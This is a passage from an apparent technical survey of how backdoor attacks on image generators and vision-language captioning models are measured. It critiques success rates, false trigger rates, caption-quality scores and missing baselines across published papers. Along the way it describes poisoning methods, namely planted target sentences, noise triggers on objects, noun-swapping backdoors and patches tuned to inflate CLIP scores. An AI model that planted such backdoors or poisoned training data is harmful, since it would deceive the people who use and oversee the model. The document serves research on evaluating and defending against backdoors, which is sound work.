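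In *MixBridge*, FID and PSNR rank the clean and backdoored models differently. A clean network for enlarging face images had an FID of 72.6 and a PSNR of 27.6. One version with three backdoors had a slightly better FID, 71.8, but a PSNR of only 25.7, which corresponds to roughly 50% more squared error. The comparison also favours the backdoored model, because it combined four networks and the clean model was only one.

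FID can miss changes in a generator too. Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, put backdoors into an already trained generator of small colour photographs. Its FID was 51.4 before the attack, 51.5 after one of their methods and 51.6 after another. They also fed the same random noise to the generator before and after the attack and measured how much each picture changed. The first method altered the pictures over 400 times as much as the second, though both changes were small. A defender who has the original generator can use this more sensitive test.

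### Averages and success rates

A backdoor error of 0.001 can mean that every triggered image has an error of 0.001, or that 99% of them reproduce the target exactly and the other 1% have an error of 0.1. To tell these cases apart, researchers can set a threshold and count the images whose error is below it. With a threshold of 0.05, the attack success rate is 100% in the first case and 99% in the second. With a threshold of 0.0005, it is 0% in the first case and still 99% in the second.

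*DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts a triggered output as a success if its error against the target is below 0.05. The paper studies diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise step by step, and tests whether a backdoor survives when someone merges two models by averaging their weights. In one test on faces, the merged model's triggered outputs had a mean error of 0.0417 against the target, a picture of a hat. Although that mean is below the threshold, only 48% of the outputs counted as successes.

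These two numbers also imply that many of the failures were near misses. The 52% of outputs that failed each had an error of at least 0.05, which accounts for 0.026 of the mean error. The remaining 0.0157 could raise at most 31% of the outputs to an error of 0.1 or more. With a threshold of 0.1, the same model and pictures would therefore have given a success rate of at least 68%.

A success rate of zero can likewise hide a partial match. When Zhang and colleagues instead removed suspicious neurons from the merged model, none of the outputs passed the threshold. But the outputs' mean error was 0.074 and their SSIM with the hat was 0.34, compared with 0.252 and almost 0 for outputs with no trace of the hat. Part of the hat may have survived, but the removal had damaged the model so badly that the resemblance could be accidental.

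Averaging over several backdoors causes a similar problem. *MixBridge* tests each model against three targets, including targets it was never trained to produce. One model with a single backdoor had a success rate of 99.5% on the target it was trained to produce and zero on the other two, so its average of 33% makes the attack look weak.

Reporting both a mean error and a success rate lets readers check one against the other. *TooBad* (Truong and Le, 2026) lists a 70% success rate and a mean MSE of 0.428 for an earlier attack on one type of generator. Even if every success had an MSE as high as 0.1, the failures would have to average about 1.2, but MSE cannot exceed 1 when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The pixel values may have had a wider range, or the table may contain a misprint.

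The average of the images' PSNRs can differ from the PSNR of their average MSE, so a paper needs to state which one it uses. If half of the images have an MSE of 0.0001 and half 0.01, their PSNRs are 40 and 20 decibels, which average 30, while the PSNR of the average MSE is 23.

### How close a clean model comes to the target

A low backdoor error may have nothing to do with a backdoor. Suppose that a clean autoencoder copies its input almost perfectly, and that the attacker's picture has brightness $c$ at some pixel. The clean model's average squared distance from the target at that pixel is then

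$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x-c)^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}(x) + \big(\mathbb{E}[x]-c\big)^2$$

The second term disappears if the target is the average training image. If the images are also fairly alike, with a standard deviation of 0.2 at each pixel, the clean model's average error against the target is 0.04, which is low enough to pass the 0.05 threshold without a backdoor.

When Truong and Le trained two earlier attacks with few poisoned examples, the backdoors failed and the models produced black images with stray marks. These images still had "abnormally low MSE and high SSIM" against the target, presumably because much of the target was dark too. They replaced the scores with crosses, which avoids a false impression of success, but printing the scores beside those of a clean model would have shown that a low error was weak evidence of success for that target.

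*MixBridge* does give this baseline. It scores similarity with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and counts anything above 0.7 as a success. In the experiment on faces, a clean model's outputs had an average similarity of 0.57 to 0.60 with the three targets. In an experiment on varied photographs, the average was about 0.45. A score of 0.6 in the face experiment would therefore not be evidence of a backdoor. Rawat and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing a target very unlike the training images, a cartoon devil's face.

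The clean model should receive the triggered images, because the trigger alone can move the output towards the target. Truong and Le adjust their trigger until an unmodified model already produces something close to the target. Jiang and colleagues do much the same, and one of their other triggers was a faint copy of the target laid over the input. They don't report how similar the clean networks' outputs are to the target. The backdoored networks score above 0.99, so this omission hardly affects the conclusion that the attack worked, but it leaves unclear how much of that similarity the trigger would produce without the backdoor.

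Salem and colleagues don't give a baseline either, but for the inverted target the baseline would be roughly one third if brightness is evenly spread. Their backdoor error on CelebA is about ninety times smaller, so the missing baseline doesn't cast doubt on that result.

A large distance from the target does not prove that a model behaved normally, either. After Zhang and colleagues applied their own defence to merged models trained on small photographs, the mean error against the target image, a hat, was 0.2406 in all 24 runs across four attacks. Varied outputs would not give the same error to four decimal places, so the trigger probably made every model produce nearly the same blank image. That failure is harmless for some purposes, but it is still a visible effect of the trigger.

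### Accidental firing

A backdoored model may also produce the target from an image without the trigger. The false trigger rate is the share of clean images for which this happens, using the same threshold as the success rate. The average clean error is a poor substitute because rare false triggers barely change it. If one clean image in 10,000 came back as the target, with an error of 0.3, the average would rise by only 0.00003.

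Detecting a backdoor that rarely fires requires many test images. Zhang and colleagues found no successes among 768 triggered pictures in some of their tests and calculated that the true success rate could still be as high as 0.5%. For 3,072 pictures, the upper limit was 0.125%. The same calculation applies to clean images.

To find the worst case, Rawat and colleagues generated a million ordinary pictures from each model and recorded the smallest squared distance to the target, summed over all pixels. This distance was 1,078 for a clean generator of small colour photographs and 337 for a generator backdoored with Salem and colleagues' method, so some ordinary outputs had moved towards the target. It stayed at 1,078 with one of Rawat and colleagues' own methods.

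The backdoor may also respond to patterns that resemble the trigger, such as a square of a slightly different colour or in another corner. Some response is unavoidable, because the output of an ordinary neural network changes continuously with its input. As the trigger gets stronger, the output has to pass through intermediate images before it reaches the target. In the one-pixel network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t)+t\,c$, with $x = 0.8$ and $c = 0.2$, a trigger at half strength ($t = 0.5$) gives 0.4, which is between the clean output of 0.8 and the target of 0.2.

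Rawat and colleagues moved the input noise gradually through the trigger value and saw the output switch rapidly from an ordinary picture to the target and back. The width of this transition matters to both attackers and defenders, but a paper that tests only the exact trigger doesn't measure it. A narrow transition makes accidental discovery unlikely, while a wider one helps an attacker whose trigger has to survive a camera or JPEG compression.

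### Measures in published attacks

The choice of measure depends partly on the target. *Tuning Just Enough* (2026) attacks text-to-image generators. Pixel distances are useless here because the targets are objects, styles or actions that can appear in many different pictures. For objects, a second model checks whether each picture contains the object, so the success rate also depends on that model's accuracy.

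| Work | Clean behaviour | Closeness to the target | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues, autoencoders | MSE | MSE | No threshold |
| Rawat and colleagues | FID, Inception Score (another measure of picture quality), change from the clean model | Squared distance | No success rate |
| Jiang and colleagues, chosen picture | SSIM | SSIM | No threshold |
| *MixBridge* | FID, PSNR, SSIM | MSE, CLIP similarity | CLIP similarity above 0.7 |
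| *BadRSSD* | Accuracy, FID | MSE, SSIM | Output is the one the attacker specified |
| *Tuning Just Enough* | FID | None by pixel | Another model recognises the object, style or action |
| Truong and Le | FID | MSE, SSIM | Low distance to the target |
| Zhang and colleagues | FID, denoising error | MSE, SSIM | MSE below 0.05 |

Success rates from different rows are not comparable. Even FIDs may not be comparable, because they depend on how many images the researchers used and how they prepared them. Zhang and colleagues compare FIDs only within their own experiments.

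A complete report on a backdoored autoencoder would contain:

- the range of the pixel values, and whether errors are sums or averages;
- the clean error of the backdoored model and of clean models of the same design, each over several training runs;
- the spread of backdoor errors across images, including the worst cases;
- the success rate at more than one threshold, with the number of images tested;
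- a clean model's distance to the target on the same triggered images;
- how often clean images and near-miss triggers produce the target.

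## Measuring caption quality and attack success

A photograph can have many correct captions, so researchers usually compare a model's caption with several that people wrote for the same image. Papers use different criteria to decide whether the caption generated for an image containing the trigger counts as the attacker's target.

### BLEU and the cost of one wrong noun

BLEU comes from machine translation. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015), in *Microsoft COCO Captions*, describe how their public evaluation server calculates it. The software counts how many words in the model's captions also occur in a human caption of the same image, called a reference. It then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. The four shares are the precisions $p_1$ to $p_4$. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a single reference, so a caption consisting of "the the the" gains little.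 BLEU-4 combines the precisions:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad b = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1-l_S/l_C}\right)$$

Here $l_C$ is the total length of the model's captions, and $l_S$ is the total length of the references closest to them in length. Without the factor $b$, a model could score well by writing very short captions that contain only words likely to appear in the references.

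Suppose that the only reference is "a brown dog runs across the grass", and a model writes "a brown cat runs across the grass". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four sequences of four words. The lengths are equal, so $b = 1$ and

$$\text{BLEU-4} = \left(\tfrac{6}{7}\cdot\tfrac{4}{6}\cdot\tfrac{2}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.49$$

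Another model writes "the dog is running on a lawn", which is true. Three of its words match ("the", "dog" and "a"), but none of its pairs of adjacent words do, so $p_2$ is zero, which makes BLEU-4 zero.

Adding more references can raise a correct caption's score. If a second person had written "a dog is running on a lawn", the true caption's score would rise from 0 to 0.84, and the false one's would stay at 0.49. Chen and colleagues measured this effect by collecting one extra human caption for each test image and scoring it as if a model had written it. These human captions had a BLEU-4 of only 0.217 with five references per image and 0.471 with forty.

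BLEU is also meant for whole test sets. The software adds up the matches over all captions before calculating the precisions, so one caption without a matching pair does not reduce the overall score to zero. Together, the two invented captions score 0.27 against the single reference. Chen and colleagues warn that BLEU performs poorly on individual sentences, which rarely contain long matches.

### ROUGE-L, METEOR and CIDEr

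ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that occurs in both captions in the same order, even if other words come between them. Dividing its length by the length of the reference gives the recall $R$, and dividing it by the length of the model's caption gives the precision $P$. The score combines the two, with somewhat more weight on recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R+\beta^2P}, \qquad \beta = 1.2$$

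The caption with the cat shares six words in order with the reference and scores 6/7, or 0.86. The true caption has "the", "dog" and "a" in the opposite order from the reference, so the longest shared series is one word and the caption scores 0.14.

METEOR pairs up individual words, and accepts synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of the same word. If $m$ words match, $P$ is $m$ divided by the length of the model's caption and $R$ is $m$ divided by the length of the reference. The software also counts the chunks, $ch$, which are unbroken runs of matching words in the same order:

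$$\text{METEOR} = \left(1-\gamma\left(\frac{ch}{m}\right)^{\theta}\right)\frac{PR}{\alpha P+(1-\alpha)R}$$

The setting $\alpha$ normally weights recall more than precision. With $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\theta = 3$, the false caption has six matches in two chunks and scores 0.84. The true caption gains a match because "running" and "runs" are forms of the same verb, but its four matches are all separate, so it scores only 0.29. Counting "lawn" as a synonym of "grass" would raise its score to 0.36.

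*CIDEr* (2014) proposed a score specifically for image descriptions, based on how far a caption agrees with the consensus of the human ones. Common words such as "a" say little about a picture, so the score gives each word or sequence $k$ a weight that depends on its rarity:

$$g_k = \frac{\text{occurrences of } k \text{ in the caption}}{\text{all sequences of that length in the caption}} \times \log\frac{\text{number of images}}{\text{number of images with } k \text{ in a reference}}$$

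For each sequence length, the weights form a list of numbers. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the caption's list and each reference's list, which is 1 when the lists have the same proportions and 0 when the caption and reference share no sequences of that length. It averages these similarities over the references, and then over the lengths from one to four words.

For the dog example, we assume that "a", "the", "is" and "on" occur in the references of every image, which gives them a weight of zero, and that all other words and sequences are equally rare. The false caption's similarity to the reference is then 4/5 for single words and 4/6, 2/5 and 1/4 for longer sequences, with an average of 0.53. The true caption shares only "dog" with the reference, and its average is 0.06.

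| Caption | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a brown cat runs across the grass (false) | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| the dog is running on a lawn (true) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

All four scores favour the false caption by a wide margin. CIDEr can narrow the gap when the wrong word is rare. If "dog" and "cat" had twice the weight of the other words, single-word similarity would be 0.50 for the false caption and 0.58 for the true one, but the longer sequences would still put the false caption ahead.

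An attack that changes one noun can therefore reverse the meaning of a caption while leaving its score close to normal. A high score on triggered images shows only that most of the wording is unchanged, so researchers have to check separately whether the noun changed.

Most published CIDEr scores use a variant called CIDEr-D, which Chen and colleagues adopted for their server because it is harder to inflate. CIDEr-D limits the credit for repeated words, lowers the score when the caption and the reference differ in length, and multiplies the result by ten. Many papers also multiply by 100, so a CIDEr of 126 means 1.26 on a scale that ends at 10. The extra human captions scored 0.854 on the server's scale with five references, or 85.4 when multiplied by 100.

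Captioning models now routinely score higher than people. For *TrojVLM*, a paper on inserting chosen text into captions, Lyu, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the vision-language model BLIP-2 on the COCO captions. The model scored 134.7 on CIDEr and 39.6 on BLEU-4, compared with a BLEU-4 of 21.7 for people. It doesn't necessarily describe pictures better, because a model trained on thousands of captions learns the most typical wording, whereas each person has their own style.

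### Scores that use the image or another model

Reference-free scores compare the caption with the image, usually through CLIP or a similar network. Other learned scores also use human-written captions, and many are trained on people's ratings of captions. A third approach uses a large language model or vision-language model to grade the caption.

*VELA* (2025) cites five studies in which the older scores agreed only weakly with human ratings. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (2025) tested established scores on captions from recent models, which are often longer and more detailed than human-written ones. These differences in length and style distorted CIDEr and similar scores, but the learned scores still worked well, and those that needed no references were generally the best at identifying good captions.

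*Rigel* (2026) also reports that learned scores agree well with people on the standard tests, but adds that most of these tests contain short captions. *BEiTScore* (2026) makes a similar criticism, even though its own reference-free score agreed with human ratings better than three scores based on large language models on nearly all of six such tests. Its network is also 20 to 60 times smaller than theirs. But leaving out a whole stage of its training made almost no difference to its results on these tests. The paper concludes that the tests mostly measure whether a short caption fits the image overall, and that they are not enough on their own.

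For backdoors that change a noun, a more relevant test is whether a score detects a wrong object in an otherwise good caption. *BEiTScore* uses one such test, nocaps-FOIL. *LLM-Free Image Captioning Evaluation in Reference-Flexible Settings* (Hirano, Wada and colleagues, 2025) uses an older one, FOIL, on which its score did better than other scores that don't use large language models. Hirano, Wada and colleagues trained their score on about 333,000 ratings from 2,360 people. If a captioner might contain a noun-swapping backdoor, a score that passes such tests would measure its utility better than BLEU, but none of the attack papers discussed in this section uses such a score.

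Hirano and colleagues avoided scoring captions with large language models because the scores tend to be higher for captions that the same model wrote. This could matter in backdoor research, where a language model sometimes writes the training examples and could later grade the results.

In *A Benchmark for Controllable Speaking-Style Captioning in Audio-Language Models* (2026), a panel of three model judges agreed with the majority of human raters on 85.9% of pairs of captions describing speech. Agreement was 93.3% when the judges rated the difference in quality as large and 73.3% when they rated it as almost none. Guessing would give about 50%. If judges of image captions behave similarly, they can reliably detect a badly damaged model, but establishing a small difference between a backdoored captioner and a clean one would take many captions.

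In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted several backdoors at once in three vision-language models. They tested two of the models with CIDEr, but had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the captions from the third, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL, because they thought CIDEr did not suit its more expressive captions. With two backdoors, Qwen2.5-VL received a grade of 2.45 on clean photographs after one older attack and 81.21 after their own. The 2.45 clearly shows a collapse in quality, but the main results include no grade for a model without a backdoor, so the 81.21 could still reflect a moderate loss.

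Reference-free scores can be unreliable on triggered images. One trigger in *BackdoorVLM* is a patch adjusted until the image has a high CLIP similarity to "a photo of a" followed by the target object. A CLIP-based score would then rate the attacker's caption too highly, because the patch raises the same similarity that the score measures. Scoring the caption against the original photograph, without the trigger, avoids this.

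### What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs whose output counts as the target. The strictest rule requires the whole output to match the target sentence exactly. *BackdoorVLM* applies this rule to backdoors that make a model answer with a fixed refusal. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used a more lenient rule in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning*. They counted captions that were "identical or approximate" to the target, "you are under attack", but gave no rule for how close an approximation had to be.

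If the attacker wants to insert a phrase into an otherwise normal caption, researchers measure success by searching the caption for that phrase. Lyu and colleagues counted a success when the exact target text appeared anywhere in the output. For a similar backdoor, *BackdoorVLM* requires the output to end with the phrase, so a caption with the phrase in the middle would count as a success only under Lyu and colleagues' criterion.

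The target can also be a single noun. In *Stealthy Targeted Backdoor Attacks against Image Captioning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) trained captioners to call a dog a cat, for example. They counted an attack as successful if the caption contained the target noun, even if the rest of the caption was wrong.

None of these rules works well when the target depends on the image, as it does when Tran and Nguyen's model answers the attacker's question. A researcher can instead prepare an expected answer for each image and count the outputs that are similar enough to it, or use another model to judge whether each output answers the question. The success rate then also depends on the similarity threshold or on the judging model's instructions and errors.

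An invented example shows how much the rule matters. An attacker wants every triggered image to produce "a cat sleeps on the sofa". A researcher adds the trigger to ten photographs of a dog on grass and gets these captions:

| Output | Number of captions |
|---|---|
| a cat sleeps on the sofa | 4 |
| a cat sleeps on the sofa and a dog runs | 1 |
| a cat is asleep on a couch | 2 |
| a brown cat runs across the grass | 1 |
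| there is no cat here, only a dog | 1 |
| a brown dog runs across the grass | 1 |

The attack success rate is anywhere from 40% to 90%:

| Rule | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| The output equals the target sentence | 40% |
| The output contains the target sentence | 50% |
| ROUGE-L between output and target is at least 0.5 | 50% |
| A careful judge finds that the output describes a cat sleeping on a sofa | 70% |
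| ROUGE-L between output and target is at least 0.4 | 80% |
| The output contains "cat" | 90% |

The search for "cat" counts a caption as a success even if it says there is no cat. Under the similarity rule, any threshold that accepts the paraphrase "a cat is asleep on a couch" also accepts "a brown cat runs across the grass", because both have a ROUGE-L of 0.47 with the target.

A single paper may measure success in several ways. *BackdoorVLM* has five kinds of target, each with its own test. The tests check for a refusal, an inserted phrase, "banana" in place of "car", the main subject of a target picture (the Mona Lisa), and opening words that show whether the model has agreed to a harmful request. A higher success rate for refusals than for word substitutions could therefore be partly due to differences between the tests.

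A clean model may also pass the test for attack success, as can happen with autoencoders. On the *BackdoorVLM* test for harmful requests, with no backdoor and no trigger, the success rate was 35.6% for LLaVA-1.5, an older open vision-language model, and 7.5% for Qwen2.5-VL. Both models had a rate of zero for the other four targets.

Fan and colleagues reduced this problem by testing only on images that showed one object of the source kind and none of the target kind, so a caption naming a real cat could not count as a success. But this restriction can leave few images. Their success rates in two experiments on Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 photographs, include 66.7%, 79.4%, 82.5% and 98.4%, each of which matches a whole number of successes out of 63. If they tested on 63 images, a rate of 82.5% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is larger than many of the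 differences between their settings.

### False triggers and confused targets

Li and colleagues applied the false trigger rate to captioning. This rate is the share of clean images that produce the target. Their definition mentions captions from "the clean model", but this seems to be a slip, because they use the rate to test the attacked model on clean images. Some papers call this quantity the attack success rate without the trigger.

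As with autoencoders, quality scores are a poor substitute for the false trigger rate. Suppose a captioner is tested on twenty clean photographs with seven-word references. It reproduces nineteen references perfectly, but in the twentieth it writes "cat" for "dog" in the third position, as in the earlier example. The false trigger rate is 5%, but BLEU-4 falls only from 1 to 0.977. Fan and colleagues give BLEU-4, CIDEr and METEOR for clean images but no false trigger rate. They take small drops in these scores as evidence that the model still works normally, but a model with such small drops could still write "cat" for "dog" on a fair number of clean images.

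A high success rate means little if the false trigger rate is also high. Lyu and colleagues tested an older attack, which they call Dynamic, on questions about images. On the VQAv2 dataset, the target sentence appeared in 97.4% of the answers to triggered images, but also in 96.8% of the answers to clean ones. On OK-VQA, the rates were 83.9% and 62.5%.

These false trigger rates also conflict with the accuracy in the same table. An answer earns credit only if it exactly matches answers that people gave, and Lyu and colleagues say they did not remove the target sentence from answers to clean images before scoring. If 96.8% of the answers contained "i have successfully attacked this model, lol", accuracy on VQAv2 could hardly exceed 3%, but they report 66.0%. On OK-VQA, it could not exceed about 38%, but they report 45.5%. Either they did remove the sentence, or some of the figures are wrong.

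When a model has several triggers, each with its own target, it can also produce the wrong target. Wang and colleagues define the target confusion rate as the share of triggered outputs that contain another trigger's target but not the correct one. They used SIG, an older attack whose trigger is a faint wave pattern, to give LLaVA-1.5 four backdoors. On COCO photographs, the success rate was 28.1%, compared with 93.3% with one backdoor.

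Some target appeared in 98.1% of the outputs, although a reader who saw only the success rate would conclude that the four backdoors had mostly failed. The confusion rate was 70.0%, meaning that this share of the outputs had the wrong target. The model had learned to detect the triggers but could barely distinguish between them. Of the outputs with a target, 28.7% had the right one, compared with the 25% expected from choosing among the four at random. For a user, such a model is about as dangerous as one that never confuses the targets, unless the harm depends on which target appears.

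### Deleting the inserted phrase

An attacker who inserts a phrase usually wants the rest of the caption to stay accurate. To measure this, Lyu and colleagues delete the target text from the outputs for triggered images before they calculate BLEU and the other scores. Suppose a model writes "a brown dog banana runs across the grass", where "banana" is the attacker's word. This caption has a BLEU-4 of 0.5 against the original reference. After the deletion, it matches the reference and scores 1.

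The score after deletion measures how much of the description remains, which the success rate does not. In one of Lyu and colleagues' comparisons on Flickr8k, an attack called Blended had a success rate of 100%, but its captions had a CIDEr of 4.5 after the deletion. The model had learned to write the attacker's text but little useful description. Lyu and colleagues' own attack had a lower success rate, 97.9%, but kept a CIDEr of 114.3.

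Deleting the target phrase before scoring makes the captions look more normal than they are, because a user still sees "banana". If the model misspells the phrase or writes only half of it, the search misses it, and the leftover text lowers the caption's quality score. The same caption also counts as a failed attack.

Removing text may also raise some scores and lower others. When the target was a full sentence, Lyu and colleagues' model had a BLEU-4 of 36.3 on clean Flickr8k images and 38.8 on triggered ones, but its METEOR fell from 31.4 to 30.5. The same happened on their other two captioning datasets and when the target was a web address. It is more likely that the model wrote slightly less about the image when it also had to produce the attacker's text than that the trigger improved its captions. Shorter descriptions tend to contain fewer mismatched words, which helps BLEU, but they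 also cover less of the reference, which hurts METEOR. Reporting the average caption length after the deletion would settle the question.

### BLEU scores that do not match

Two studies, one by Li and colleagues and one by Fan and colleagues, attacked captioners that use attention, a mechanism for focusing on different parts of the image while writing each word. Both tested a captioner with the ResNet-101 image network on the Flickr8k dataset. Without a backdoor, Li and colleagues' captioner had a BLEU-4 of 59.13, while Fan and colleagues' had 0.221, or 22.1 on the same scale.

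Differences in training are unlikely to explain so large a gap. BLIP-2, a much newer and larger model, reached only 36.9 on Flickr8k in Lyu and colleagues' tests. The higher figure also implies an implausible amount of word-for-word agreement. Dividing the fourth power of BLEU-4 by the third power of BLEU-3 gives the four-word precision multiplied by the length factor $b$. The result is about 41% for Li and colleagues' captioner, compared with about 7% for the extra human captions on COCO, which also had five references.

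Li and colleagues may have used a different formula, prepared the text differently or compared the captions with something other than the usual references. The paper gives too little detail to tell. Chen and colleagues set up their server partly because implementations of the same score often differed, and a common server would make results comparable.

The discrepancy affects comparisons between papers more than comparisons within one. If Li and colleagues scored all their models the same way, the drop from 59.13 for the clean captioner to 56.72 for the backdoored one still indicates a small loss. But a reader comparing the two papers would conclude that Li and colleagues' backdoored captioner was more than twice as good as Fan and colleagues' clean one.

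### A baseline from before fine-tuning

In *BackdoorVLM*, backdoored models had higher CIDEr scores for their captions than clean models did. Qwen2.5-VL scored 37.6 without a backdoor and between 136 and 139 with one. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 106.1 to about 126.

The clean figures come from the original models, before any fine-tuning. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning each model on 20,000 clean examples and a small number of poisoned ones. The clean examples included COCO captions, and the CIDEr test also uses COCO captions as references, so the models learned the references' style. COCO instructed its annotators to write at least eight words, describe the important parts of the scene and leave out unimportant details, whereas a general-purpose model tends to say more. LLaVA-1.5 probably gained less because its original training already included similar data.

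Length alone can account for a very low score. CIDEr-D multiplies the similarity between a caption and a reference by

$$e^{-(l_c-l_s)^2/(2\cdot 6^2)}$$

where $l_c$ and $l_s$ are their lengths in words. With a reference of ten words, a caption of twenty words keeps a quarter of its score, and one of forty words keeps less than a hundred-thousandth, however accurate it is.

*BackdoorVLM* warns that CIDEr may change substantially with fine-tuning because the form and style of the answers change. But the effect of the backdoor on captions remains unknown. If fine-tuning on the clean examples alone had raised Qwen2.5-VL to 145, the backdoor would have lowered its score by about seven points, yet the comparison with 37.6 would still show a gain of 100. The proper baseline is a model fine-tuned in the same way on the same data without the poisoned examples.

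Lyu and colleagues came closer to this. They fine-tuned BLIP-2 on clean captions, used the result as their clean model, and then trained it further to add the backdoor. On clean Flickr8k images, CIDEr rose from 113.5 to between 114.7 and 116.9, depending on the target. The extra training may explain the gain, so an even better baseline would be a model given the same amount of extra training on clean data.

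Some of the attacks in *BackdoorVLM* failed, and their results partly substitute for the missing baseline. In the attack meant to make LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer, using a small image patch as the trigger produced no refusals, and the model's CIDEr was 126.0. With a trigger word in the prompt, the attack succeeded every time and CIDEr was 126.4. For Qwen2.5-VL, the patch worked on 5.2% of inputs and the word on 99.9%, with CIDEr at 138.1 and 138.0. A working backdoor thus seems to lower CIDEr very little beyond any effect of the poisoned training data itself.

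*BackdoorVLM* also measures utility by accuracy on questions about images, and the same comparison helps here. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy was 76.7% before fine-tuning, 75.3% with the failed backdoor and 75.2% with the working one. *BackdoorVLM* reports the loss as a minor effect of the attack, but most of it probably comes from the fine-tuning.

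## Replacing a whole caption or a single noun

Early captioning backdoors replaced the whole caption with a fixed text unrelated to the picture. Fan and colleagues later changed one noun and left the rest of the sentence alone, which is harder to train into a model and harder for a reader to notice.

### One caption for every triggered image

Kwon and Lee (2022), in *Toward Backdoor Attacks for Image Captioning Model in Deep Neural Networks*, used a patch covering 4% of the image. According to Fan and colleagues, they put the patch in the lower right corner and replaced the caption with a single rare word. On COCO photographs, the average attack success rate was 96.67%. The average error rate on clean images was 9.65%, but a captioner without a backdoor also makes errors, so the backdoor may not have caused all of them.

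Li and colleagues had presented a less visible trigger at a conference three months earlier, in May 2022. They used software to find the objects in each photograph and added random noise to each object's region, with a strength of 20 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. The trigger differs between images because the number, size and position of the objects vary. They then replaced all five captions of each poisoned photograph with "you are under attack". The victim trained Show, Attend and Tell, a captioner with attention, on the altered data as usual.

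This data-level attack required a lot of poisoned data. Li and colleagues poisoned 30% of the training set, which for Flickr8k means 1,800 of 6,000 photographs and 9,000 copies of the same sentence. A victim who sorted the captions alphabetically would find the copies immediately. Li and colleagues also poisoned 30% of the validation set, the separate images used to decide when to stop training. They did not test the attack with a clean validation set, which might cause training to stop at a different point.

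They call their attack the first backdoor in a neural captioner. Lee, Kim and Ryou (2020) had already attacked a captioner through its training data in *Poisoning Attack on Show and Tell Model and Defense Using Autoencoder*, so the claim holds only if that attack does not count as a backdoor.

### Noise on the objects against a plain patch

For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained captioners with a white square as the trigger, 15 pixels wide for Flickr8k and 18 for Flickr30k. These squares cover less than 0.5% of a 256-by-256-pixel image, about a tenth of the share that Kwon and Lee's patch covered.

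The test sets had 1,000 photographs each. The software found no object in some of them, which left 971 triggered images for Flickr8k and 982 for Flickr30k. Li and colleagues give only percentages, but each percentage fits exactly one whole number of images:

| | Noise on objects | White square | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k, attack success | 94.64% (919 of 971) | 90.83% (882 of 971) | 3.2 |
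| Flickr8k, false triggers | 4.94% (48 of 971) | 2.37% (23 of 971) | 3.0 |
| Flickr30k, attack success | 97.56% (958 of 982) | 96.03% (943 of 982) | 1.9 |
| Flickr30k, false triggers | 2.44% (24 of 982) | 1.63% (16 of 982) | 1.3 |

(The false trigger rates do not fit a total of 1,000, so Li and colleagues probably left out the same photographs there.)

The last column divides the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ by its standard error, the typical size of a difference that arises by chance when $n$ images are tested with each trigger:

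$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Chance produces a difference of more than two standard errors in about one comparison in twenty. On Flickr8k, then, the noise trigger very probably worked more often than the white square, and it also fired by accident more often. On Flickr30k, both differences are in the same direction, but neither is clearly larger than chance would produce.

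Even the Flickr8k result comes from one training run per trigger, with one random seed. The calculation accounts for the choice of test photographs but not for variation between training runs, which could be larger.

The extra false triggers may occur because the noise changes from image to image, which forces the model to learn something more general, perhaps graininess on an object. Ordinary photographs of gravel, fur or a dim room can also be grainy, whereas few contain a white square of a fixed size. Li and colleagues do not investigate this explanation.

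They describe a false trigger rate below 5% as evidence that the backdoor stays hidden. But the target sentence is conspicuous, and a buyer could find it by captioning a few dozen clean photographs. A trigger that is harder to see can make the backdoor easier to discover this way. At the Flickr8k rates, captioning 100 clean images would produce "you are under attack" at least once with a probability of more than 99% for the noise trigger, the less visible of the two, and about 91% for the white square.

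Li and colleagues also report that quality on clean images fell by less than 1%. On Flickr8k, this is true only of BLEU-1, which counts single words. BLEU-4 fell by more than two points with either trigger.

Later attacks of this type did less damage to the model's normal performance and gave the attacker more choice. *Backdoor in Seconds* (2024) edits BLIP, an already trained captioner. The edited model wrote a preset caption for triggered images, while its scores on clean COCO images stayed the same on five measures of caption quality. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* (2026), the trigger itself carries the target caption, so the attacker doesn't have to settle on one in advance. The output matches the target in meaning but not word for word. In one example, the target described smiling people around a table in a dimly lit room, and the model wrote about a group at a table in what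 seemed to be a restaurant at night. This output had a similarity score of 0.80 out of 1 and was judged a success in a manual check.

### Changing one noun

Fan and colleagues wanted to avoid repeating the same sentence across poisoned captions, because a data owner can spot the repetition and a reader will find the sentence absurd. In their attack, a model given a photograph of a dog with the trigger on it should describe the scene normally but write "cat" instead of "dog". The poisoned captions differ from one another, as captions normally do.

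The threat model is a data-level attacker who knows neither the victim's other training data nor the exact model. By default, the attacker can add poisoned examples amounting to up to 5% of the dataset. In each example, the trigger alters a 16×16-pixel square of a 256×256 image, changing each pixel value by at most 20 levels.

Replacing a single noun gives a weak training signal. A captioner's loss adds up the error on every word, so replacing a ten-word caption changes ten terms of the sum, while replacing one noun directly changes only one. Training also doesn't directly indicate which part of the image the new noun refers to. If a poisoned photograph shows a dog under a cloudy sky and its caption mentions a cat, the model may learn to associate "cat" with the trigger, the dog or, in Fan and colleagues' example, the cloud. In the last case, the trigger has little effect, and the model starts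 to mention cats when captioning clean photographs of clouds. Three features of the attack are meant to prevent this.

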